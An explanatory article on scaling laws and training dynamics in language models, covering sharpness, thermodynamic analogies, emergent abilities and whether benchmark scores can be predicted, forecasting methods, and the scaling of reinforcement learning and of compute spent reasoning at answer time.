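In a valley of constant width, training at a sharpness of 21 would diverge. Real valleys vary in width. Bouncing between the walls raises the loss more where the valley is narrow, so the slope also pushes the network towards wider, flatter parts, and does so more strongly when the bounces are bigger. Damian and colleagues worked out this mechanism in 2022. Once sharpness falls below 2/η, the bouncing dies down, and sharpness can rise again.

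Theory explains why sharpness stops rising better than it explains why sharpness rises. Researchers have proved that sharpness rises in networks without nonlinear units, but they have no quantitative explanation for realistic networks. The rule is also specific to full-batch training, while developers of large models use small random batches and more complicated optimizers. Larger learning rates and smaller batches still tend to give flatter solutions, but no theory of small-batch training or these optimizers is as complete.

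### Temperature and pressure

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, take the comparison with physics further. They describe the loss surface as a river at the bottom of a steep valley:

L(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x²

The network drifts slowly along the river, y, while noise from the random batches makes it bounce quickly across the valley, x. With simple gradient descent and a constant learning rate η, the bouncing settles to an average extra loss of ησ²/4, where σ is the strength of the noise. This doesn't depend on the steepness a. Similarly, each vibrating atom in a hot solid has the same average energy whether the bonds holding it are stiff or soft. The learning rate corresponds to the solid's temperature. If the learning rate drops suddenly, the extra loss falls exponentially towards a new level, as a hot object cools to the temperature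 of its surroundings.

To test this, the group trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters in several runs of 10,000 steps, lowering the learning rate to a different value at the end of each. Except at the smallest values, the final loss was close to the predicted straight line, 3.145 + 110η, where η is the final learning rate. Below a final rate of about 0.00005, the loss rose again, which the group attributes to the rate falling too fast for the bouncing to settle.

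Liu and colleagues call the thermodynamic correspondences "analogies" and derive them for a surface with two variables, using several approximations. They leave out momentum and weight decay and treat the river as straight, and their language-model experiments cover only the early part of training. A summary from IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes the laws as "exact mathematical consequences" of how language models train and says the tests covered models with billions of parameters, but the paper supports neither claim.

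A stricter correspondence exists for networks whose output stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by one number. Normalisation layers give many networks roughly this property. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, treat the d weights of such a network as a single arrow in d dimensions. Noisy updates lengthen the arrow and weight decay shortens it, until it settles at a length r. If pressure P is the strength of weight decay, volume V is r²/2, and temperature T is a suitable combination of learning rate, weight decay and noise, then

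PV = RT, with R = (d − 1)/2

This is the ideal gas law. Its derivation assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, which is untrue of real networks, but two predictions still held for an image classifier with 43,692 parameters after a million training steps. The arrow's length was close to the predicted value except at high learning rates and strong weight decay. This is a weak test of the gas comparison, because the length also follows from the ordinary equations of training. A more telling test is the prediction relating the learning rate and weight decay to entropy, a measure of how widely the weights wander, which held to within about 3%.

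Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give two reasons for caution about comparisons with the gas laws. The loss depends on the data and is not strictly a physical energy, and training may not reach the equilibrium that those laws assume. Language model training usually stops while the loss is still falling.

### Do different networks come to represent things alike?

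A network turns each input into lists of numbers, called internal representations. The individual numbers in two networks need not match, but researchers can check whether both networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. In 2024, Huh and colleagues reported that as language models improved, their representations became more like those of vision models, especially in the larger models. They argued that networks are converging on a shared representation of the world.

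The strength of the trend depends on how researchers measure similarity. One measure might compare only each input's nearest neighbours in the two networks, while another might compare all the distances between inputs. Two networks can match on the first measure but not the second. According to Simon and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that the apparent convergence depends crucially on this choice. Anyone who claims that all good networks become alike therefore needs to specify in what respect.

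Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that image generators with quite different designs produced nearly identical pictures when they started from the same random noise. This is strong evidence that the generators had learned similar functions, at least in that setting, but it doesn't show how similar their internal workings were.

### Universality and zooming out

Physicists call it universality when systems that differ in their details behave the same way on a large scale. For example, certain magnets and fluids follow power laws with the same exponents near the temperatures at which they change state.

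Renormalisation explains why. Suppose a grid is made of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. We replace every block of nine with a single magnet that points the way most of them do, work out how the new magnets affect one another, and repeat. As we do this, most details of the original forces stop mattering and only a few properties remain important. Two materials that share those properties look the same at large enough scales.

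Loss-curve collapse resembles a standard test in physics, in which measurements from systems of different sizes fall on one curve after rescaling. Qiu and colleagues suggest that starting from collapse might lead to a deeper explanation of neural scaling laws, as renormalisation did for power laws in physics, but this is only a proposal so far. Neural scaling exponents also vary with the training data, so no single set of values applies to all networks.

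Simon and colleagues also compare the similarity between networks to evolution, where unrelated species facing similar problems often arrive at similar solutions. If this comparison holds, networks are alike because their data are alike, and studying a network largely means studying the structure of its data. Under the comparison with renormalisation, networks are alike because details of the network stop mattering at large scale. Both explanations could be true, and experiments that change the data while keeping the network fixed, or the reverse, can help separate them.

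The examples in this section make training look more regular than it is, because researchers seldom publish measurements that show no pattern. Simon and colleagues warn that most aggregate quantities follow no simple law, but add that some may look irregular only until someone plots them against the right variable. The loss curves of different-sized models looked different until Qiu's group rescaled them, and the best learning rate seemed to change with network width until theorists worked out how to adjust for it. Other useful quantities may prove regular after a similar change of variable, but until someone finds it, developers cannot forecast them from smaller runs.

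## From loss to abilities: whether benchmark scores can be predicted

Developers care about loss mainly as a sign of what a model will be able to do. They measure abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or problems with known answers. Benchmark scores have proved much harder to forecast than loss. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that particular abilities can appear without warning even though average loss is predictable. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

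Ganguli's group compared loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to one day's weather. Each task is such a small part of what a model predicts that performance on it can change quickly while the average loss changes smoothly. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a larger model cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to zero. The average loss falls by only 0.00005, far less than the roughly 0.02 variation caused by a network's random starting values.

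### Reports of abrupt jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Many of their cases used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model gets no further training. For each ability they listed the scale at which it appeared:

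| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers, after extra training on writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering exam questions (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
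| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row shows that a flat curve can be misleading. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context at any size, and its developers suggested that the network design or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with a similar design and more compute.

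The first row shows that the threshold depends on more than the ability being tested. A tiny model could add eight-digit numbers once it had learned to write out the steps. Wei and colleagues stressed that better data could also lower a threshold, and this soon happened when Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

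In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a different explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that abilities usually improve smoothly, and that researchers create the jumps by scoring answers as entirely right or entirely wrong.

Suppose that an answer consists of L tokens and that a model gets each one right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is

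success ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 per token is a large improvement, but it hardly changes the score. The smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.95 turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. The size of the test also matters. A model in the first row solves about one problem in a thousand, so on a test of 100 problems it will score zero about nine times out of ten and seem to lack the ability completely.

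Taking logarithms of the formula gives −log(success) ≈ L × (loss per token). If the loss per token follows a power law, so does the negative logarithm of the success rate. OpenAI used this form to predict GPT-4's coding results.

Schaeffer's group tested the explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the group scored answers by exact match, the ability to do longer sums seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When it scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. With many more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

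The group then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. Over 92% of those reports used either exact match or a multiple-choice rule that gives a point only if the right option has the highest probability. That figure is harder to interpret without knowing what share of all tasks used those rules. In a more direct test on Google's LaMDA models, the jumps in multiple-choice results disappeared when the group switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

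Wei's group had already found that, on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was improving in models whose scores were still near chance. But they called the scoring rule an incomplete explanation, partly because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where a model only has to choose an option.

The ten-token example does not apply to those tasks. A small shift in probability can still turn a wrong choice into a right one, but questions differ in difficulty. If the answer to each question became correct at a different scale, the score over thousands of questions would rise gradually. A sudden rise requires many answers to become correct at about the same scale, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

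The formula doesn't provide a forecast either, because it needs the accuracy per token on the task itself, which loss on general text doesn't reveal. It also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer's group acknowledged is untrue. When a model adds numbers, for example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong.

There is also the practical objection that people often care about the all-or-nothing score. A program with one wrong token may not run, and knowing that the other tokens were right is of little use to its user. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this point and adds that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. A smooth measure helps a forecaster only if they choose it beforehand and can convert it back into the score people care about.

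### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied to Schaeffer's group by plotting scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, regardless of their size or how long they had trained.

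On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems.

For the two exam benchmarks, Du's group checked whether the scoring rule caused the threshold. The probability that the models gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, also stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but it can improve without a model getting any better at identifying the correct option. On a question with four options, a model that assigns 100% probability to a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while a model that assigns 25% to each option scores 0.75.

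This is good evidence that some thresholds are real. Because loss is easy to forecast, it also makes them partly predictable, but only for someone who already knows where the threshold is. Results from models with a loss of 2.5 did not reveal the threshold at 2.2. That figure is also specific to one mixture of text and one vocabulary. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), summarising later work in *Small-Scale Experiments*, write that models with equal loss have equal ability, even when their sizes, network designs and vocabularies differ, as long as the pretraining data is the same. Two developers' models trained on different data can therefore have the same loss but different abilities.

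The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples, and in networks' internal representations during a single training run. They don't yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal workings.

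### Predicting a score in two steps

A common forecasting method treats the problem as two easier ones. First, a developer trains a series of small models and measures each one's task loss, meaning its loss on the benchmark's correct answers alone. Task loss changes even while the score is stuck at chance, so the developer can fit a power law with a floor to it and extrapolate to the large model's compute. The second step converts task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

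accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the task loss, b is the score from guessing, and b + a is the highest score the curve can reach. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between those two, and k sets how steep the curve is. The developer fits this curve to models that have already made some progress on the task. Meta's Llama 3 team used a two-step method with task loss. Other researchers use loss on general text instead.

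With invented constants for a test with four options (b = 0.25, a = 0.70, k = 10, L₀ = 1.0), and a task loss that starts at 1.5 and falls towards a floor of 0.5 with an exponent of 0.15, the two steps give:

| Compute, FLOP | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.50 | 25% |
| 10²¹ | 1.21 | 33% |
| 10²² | 1.00 | 60% |
| 10²³ | 0.86 | 82% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.75 | 90% |

The loss falls by less at each step, but accuracy rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again. In the middle of the curve, an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy by nearly 9 percentage points. At the bottom, the same error makes almost no difference, but the scores of models there also give almost no information about L₀ and k. A developer with only the first row could therefore forecast the task loss but not when accuracy would start to rise quickly.

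### Predicting from other people's models

Few researchers can afford to train their own series of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that others had already released. These models differ too much in data and method for one law to relate compute to scores, so the group replaced compute with a measure of general ability.

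"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. It then used principal component analysis to find the few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first combination, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. A second, weighted towards mathematics and code, and a third, mainly for programming, brought the total to about 97%.

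Within each family, these ability scores S rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S ≈ θ·log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some families turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. To predict performance on a new task, the group pooled all the families and fitted one S-shaped curve from ability scores to accuracy.

The group fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested the curves' predictions on 30 stronger models. It chose four tasks from Wei's list of emergent abilities, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, it lowered the compute limit to a quarter because many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. The curves predicted the stronger models' scores well, and much better than curves based on compute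 did. With so many models, the supposed jumps turned out to be steep but smooth climbs. Results from only five models spread over several orders of magnitude could easily show just the two ends of such a climb.

Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up. In another test, they used the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, and the method succeeded. This test is weaker evidence because the group held out only the top tenth of the models on each agent benchmark.

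The method predicts a model's score on a hard task from its scores on standard benchmarks, so it usually requires the finished model. To forecast the score of a model that doesn't exist yet, a researcher must assume that its family's line relating ability to compute will continue.

### Predicting written answers

Most of this work concerns multiple-choice questions. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied problems that require a model to write out an answer. They measured pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, its pass-at-100 is 63%, so repeated attempts reveal abilities that a single attempt would miss.

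The group tested models from the Pythia family, with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, on 128 GSM8K problems. It compared three laws for the negative logarithm of the pass rate. One used only compute:

−log(pass-at-k) = E(k) + A(k)·C^(−α(k))

Another law replaced compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens, as in Hoffmann's formula. The last used the probability that each model assigned to the benchmark's reference solutions. The group fitted each law to models trained with less compute and used it to predict the result for the model trained with the most.

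All three laws predicted about equally well. With the compute law, the forecasts for 1 and 100 attempts became reliable once the fit included a model within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. The remaining error was about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 5%, this would mean a forecast between about 3.7% and 6.7%. The constants in the reference-solution law settled much sooner, using models with as little as a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. This is surprising because the reference can be just one of a huge number of correct solutions. But forecasting with this law also requires predicting the probability of the reference solution, which adds error.

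The fitted floor, E, is a reason to distrust long extrapolations. For a single attempt, E was about 2, which would limit the pass rate to e^(−2), or about 14%, at any amount of compute. Models from other families have scored far higher on GSM8K, so this limit applies at most to Pythia's training recipe. With 100 or more attempts, the floor disappeared. The evidence covers only one benchmark and one model family.

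### How often the laws fail

Successful examples don't show how often a method works. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) classified all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They counted a task as predictable if its score lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this criterion. On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped, fell as loss improved, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

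The 39% is probably a low estimate of what is possible. The tasks whose scores jumped fitted an S-shaped curve better than a straight line, so a two-step method might predict some of them if the small models' scores have already begun to rise. Lourie's group also presents the result as a finding about current practice. However, the tasks came from well-known benchmarks, and the failures were easy to find.

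Small changes in procedure could alter the result. Models trained on one collection of text seemed better at answering questions in conversation than models trained on another when the group measured loss on ordinary web text, but worse when it measured loss on computer code. On a benchmark of common-sense questions, one team's scores improved steadily and another's changed direction, though the teams had used different numbers of answer options. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one team saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

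Some of the disorder may come from poor tuning. Errors from badly tuned small models carry over into benchmark forecasts based on them. In 2026, Lourie and colleagues experimented on models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, varying the number of training settings they tried at each size. With 4 settings per size, even the scaling law for loss did not show up. With 64 it was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

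### Neural networks as forecasters

Hu and colleagues suspected that no single formula could cover so many kinds of curve. They trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs, which covered 66 tasks and models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network predicts a model's later scores from its scores over the first fifth of training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens.

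On new runs, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task, even though the curves were given the true future loss. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curves. It also did well on tasks it wasn't trained on, on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and on a model that wasn't a pure transformer. Its uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate, with 77.6% of the true scores falling inside ranges meant to contain 80%.

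About nine-tenths of the improvement came from using the same run's earlier scores, and only a tenth from the token probabilities, so the network is mostly good at continuing a curve that has already started. A developer has to complete the first fifth of a run before getting a forecast, which therefore extends over only a factor of five in compute. The forecast can help a developer stop a bad run early, but not decide whether to start one.

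### When identical runs differ

All these methods assume that the same training recipe produces the same abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the group tested them on 40-digit numbers.

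At many sizes, the 200 runs split into two groups. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and the rest mostly failed. The share of successes rose gradually with model size. But a researcher who trains one model at each size sees only one success or failure per size, so the curve seems to jump at a point that depends partly on luck. The curve can also fall. If half the runs succeed at one size and 80% at the next, there is a one-in-ten chance that the smaller model succeeds and the larger one fails.

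The split appeared suddenly. No model with fewer than three layers learned to handle the longer numbers well, but some three-layer models did, even though most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes. There was therefore a true minimum size, and it was smaller than a single series of runs would usually suggest.

The split remained when Zhao's group replaced exact match with a continuous measure (the highest loss on any token in the answer), so the scoring rule did not cause it.

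Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the group took two existing models from the Qwen2.5 family, randomised part of the final layers 80 times, and trained each copy further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the text, most copies of the smaller model, with 500 million parameters, scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score from guessing. Above 20%, all of them reached about 25% or better. Every copy of the larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached that level at the 10% mixture. Loss on the correct answers also formed separate groups, but the average pretraining loss did not, so it couldn't be used to tell which copies had learned the task.

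This result mostly reflects models learning a format, and format learning may also explain some of the jumps on MMLU in ordinary pretraining. It can't explain all of Du's thresholds, because the same models improved from the start on a reading test with a very similar multiple-choice format. We also don't know how often full-scale training runs split this way, since hardly anyone trains a very large model twice. If runs do split, a forecast has to give both the probability that a run acquires an ability and the score it will reach if it does.

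### Which tasks have been predictable, and over what range

The successful forecasts cover quite different distances:

| Task | Basis of the forecast | Furthest success |
|---|---|---|
| Short programming problems, without the hardest | Smaller models built with the same methods | 1,000 times the compute (GPT-4) |
| School mathematics with written solutions | Smaller or less trained models of the same family | About 100 times the compute |
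| Word puzzles and questions in Persian | Benchmark scores of many public models | From models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 to the largest Llama 3.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | First fifth of the same training run | Five times the compute |

Prediction accuracy varies widely, even among multiple-choice tests. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, Hu and colleagues' neural network was off by 0.5 percentage points on average, and the S-shaped curves by 4.0. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the network was off by 5.3 points and the curves by 6.5. On MMLU, the curves were off by 3.6 points, hardly better than always guessing the average score of the training runs, which was off by 3.9.

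Forecasts have worked best for tasks on which smaller models succeed some of the time and which resemble ordinary text or other benchmarks. They have worked worst where every smaller model scores at chance level, where success depends on finding a general rule, and where scores fall before they rise as models get larger. Every forecast requires someone to choose the task in advance. Users can ask a language model for almost anything, and Ganguli and colleagues point out that some abilities stay unknown, even to the developer, until somebody happens to try them.

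## Scaling reinforcement learning and time spent reasoning

Besides pretraining, developers now use compute for reinforcement learning and for letting the trained model write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Both can help a model correctly answer questions it would otherwise get wrong, but pretraining loss does not measure these improvements.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct results, which it can reach in its own words. The model can become much better at solving equations without getting any better at predicting the next word of a news article, and scores have risen this way while loss stayed the same. Longer reasoning doesn't change the model's parameters. Loss is measured without letting the model write anything before it predicts, so it is the same whether the model later spends a second or an hour on each question.

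### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a law that relates reinforcement-learning compute to performance. In their set-up, a model writes 16 solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program checks each final answer. Training makes solutions that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance of a useful mixture is

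1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

This is about 2% when p is 0.001, 15% when p is 0.01, almost 100% when p is 0.5 and 15% again when p is 0.99. Progress on any one problem should therefore be slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near the end.

The group fitted an S-shaped curve of this kind:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate on problems kept out of training, and R₀ is its value at the start. C is compute, measured in hours of use of one graphics processor (GPU-hours). A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness. Rearranging gives

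(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C/C_mid)^B

The ratio of the gain already made to the gain still to come is a power law in compute. Far beyond C_mid, the remaining gain shrinks as C^(−B), so the curve has the same form as the law for loss, except that it rises toward a ceiling instead of falling toward a floor. But the exponents are much larger. With B at 1.70, the value for the group's longest run, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes only about 13 times as much compute, while halving the reducible loss in pretraining takes roughly 90 times as much.

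### The longest run

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. One run used 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri's group fitted the curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, which gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the later results stayed close to the curve. A power law fitted to the same results gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours matched the results up to 45,000 hours.

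The test is easier than it sounds because the forecast rise was small. By the fitted constants, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000, so its pass rate rose by at most about 3 percentage points in between. That is barely more than the uncertainty in a fitted ceiling, which the group estimated at about 2 points either way from three repeats of a shorter run. The fit did correctly predict that the curve would flatten, and roughly where.

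Some changes to the training recipe moved the ceiling:

| Run | Ceiling, A | GPU-hours to half the gain, C_mid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batch of 2,048 solutions instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Room for about 32,000 tokens per solution instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

The larger batch and the longer solutions raised the maximum performance but slowed progress towards it. By the fitted curves, the standard run had made 70% of its total gain after 4,000 hours, and the large-batch run only 15%. A developer who compared the two in a short experiment would therefore probably choose the standard run, even though its maximum is lower.

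Other choices, such as how the training program averages over solutions of different lengths or rescales their scores, mainly changed the speed. But whether a choice affects the ceiling seems to depend on what else is in the recipe. In early experiments with a simpler recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a different update rule also raised it substantially. When the group later removed these improvements one at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling changed by no more than 0.02. On Scout, the more precise arithmetic helped again.

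The curve also holds only if training stays stable. Training with a recipe modelled on one from the Chinese company DeepSeek broke down after 6,000 hours, as more and more solutions reached the length limit. A curve fitted to the early results does not predict this breakdown.

### Later tests

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, asked how the curve changes with model size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and fitted the share of test problems that each model got wrong:

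error = b(N)·C^(−k(N)), with k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

The exponent k grows with model size N but levels off towards a limit, K. A fit to the models with up to 32 billion parameters predicted k well for the 72-billion-parameter model, and the same formula also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models. Up to 25 passes over the same set of problems worked about as well as new problems, whereas in pretraining the benefit of repeated text starts to fade after about four passes.

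This is a power law with no limit short of a perfect score, which is the form that Khatri's group rejected. The two results are compatible if Tan's runs ended while their models were still improving, since a short stretch of an S-curve can look like many other curves. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-curve and a straight line in log C to the first 200 steps of the same two runs. The fits were often nearly indistinguishable over that range, so they could not show which curve each run would follow. When training continued to almost twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone kept closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

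Forecasts are also less reliable for problems unlike those used in training. Khatri and colleagues tested on problems from the same collection they used for training. Cheng's group also tested on coding and planning, where extrapolations were much less reliable than in mathematics. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, training on mathematics barely helped with code or science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

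An increase in reward can also overstate how much a model has improved at its tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training one of them for office work. The reward, which included penalties for faults such as badly formed commands, rose from 58.9% to 80.2%. Excluding the penalties, it rose from 69.3% to 80.3%, so about half of the gain came from avoiding penalties rather than completing more tasks.

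The slow start of the S-curve raises a harder problem, which is that training has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies this in a small artificial world where an agent has to discover a new action. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that contained a success with that action. The agent learned the action and applied it widely if this number was high enough; otherwise, training only strengthened old habits. Near the threshold, the result depended on chance, so a single run could be misleading in either direction. A formula fitted to thirteen training recipes predicted the outcome for a left-out recipe that lay between the others, but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes.

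Developers are training with far more compute than the published fits cover. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 GPUs. If all the GPUs ran throughout, that is about 7 million GPU-hours, 70 times the longest run by Khatri's group. Reflection AI saw scores keep rising with "no sign of a plateau". This result is compatible with a ceiling, because Beam is a much larger model trained on many more kinds of task, and either difference could raise the ceiling or delay reaching it.

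Another approach extrapolates the model's parameters instead of its score. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* found that the main part of the parameter change grows almost linearly during training. Across 13 models and 10 algorithms, an early stretch of a run was enough to estimate the final update. This made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

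### Reading a logarithmic compute axis

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, with two charts of accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to answer. In both, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Using about 100 times as much compute to answer raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. The slope for training compute was about half as steep, so the same improvement would take about 10,000 times as much training compute.

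In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that many people had misread charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis. A straight line on such a chart means that the resources needed for steady progress grow exponentially, which is typical of brute force. A straight line means exponential progress only when the vertical axis is logarithmic, as in charts of Moore's law.

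Simple repetition produces the same line. Take an invented benchmark with four equally large groups of problems, which a model solves on 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of attempts. Count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds:

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

After the first step, each tenfold increase adds about 24 points because the model gets enough attempts to reach the next group, although its reasoning never improves. Ord points to the 2024 paper *Large Language Monkeys*, in which repeated sampling gave similar, nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80% on several real benchmarks. The shape of o1's line was therefore very weak evidence of skilled reasoning.

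The argument is limited because repeated sampling works only if something, such as a program that tests code, can identify the correct attempt, whereas a reasoning model has to choose an answer itself. Ord thought that o1 probably did beat brute force, but that OpenAI's charts couldn't show by how much.

Ord made a similar complaint about o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. It scored 88% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, where o1 had scored 32%. But that version of o3 used more than 1,000 times the compute of the cheapest o1 setting, at about $3,000 per task, and OpenAI had also tuned it on the benchmark. The chart had no point at which the two models cost the same. Ord wanted a real advance to be shown with curves that overlap in cost, with brute force plotted beside them. If a curve only moves left, the same score has become cheaper by a constant factor, whereas a higher plateau or a steeper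 slope would be a more significant improvement.

In 2026, Cheng's group compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Most often, especially in mathematics, training raised accuracy on one attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, one trained model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

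Their reading of 3,840 solutions from the trained Qwen3 model suggests why. The model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24 before training. Yet about 13% of its solutions used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, though the base model might have used some of these strategies in a larger sample. At least in mathematics, much of what reinforcement learning adds is first-attempt success on problems that the base model could have solved through repeated sampling, which takes more compute.

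### Which traits spread

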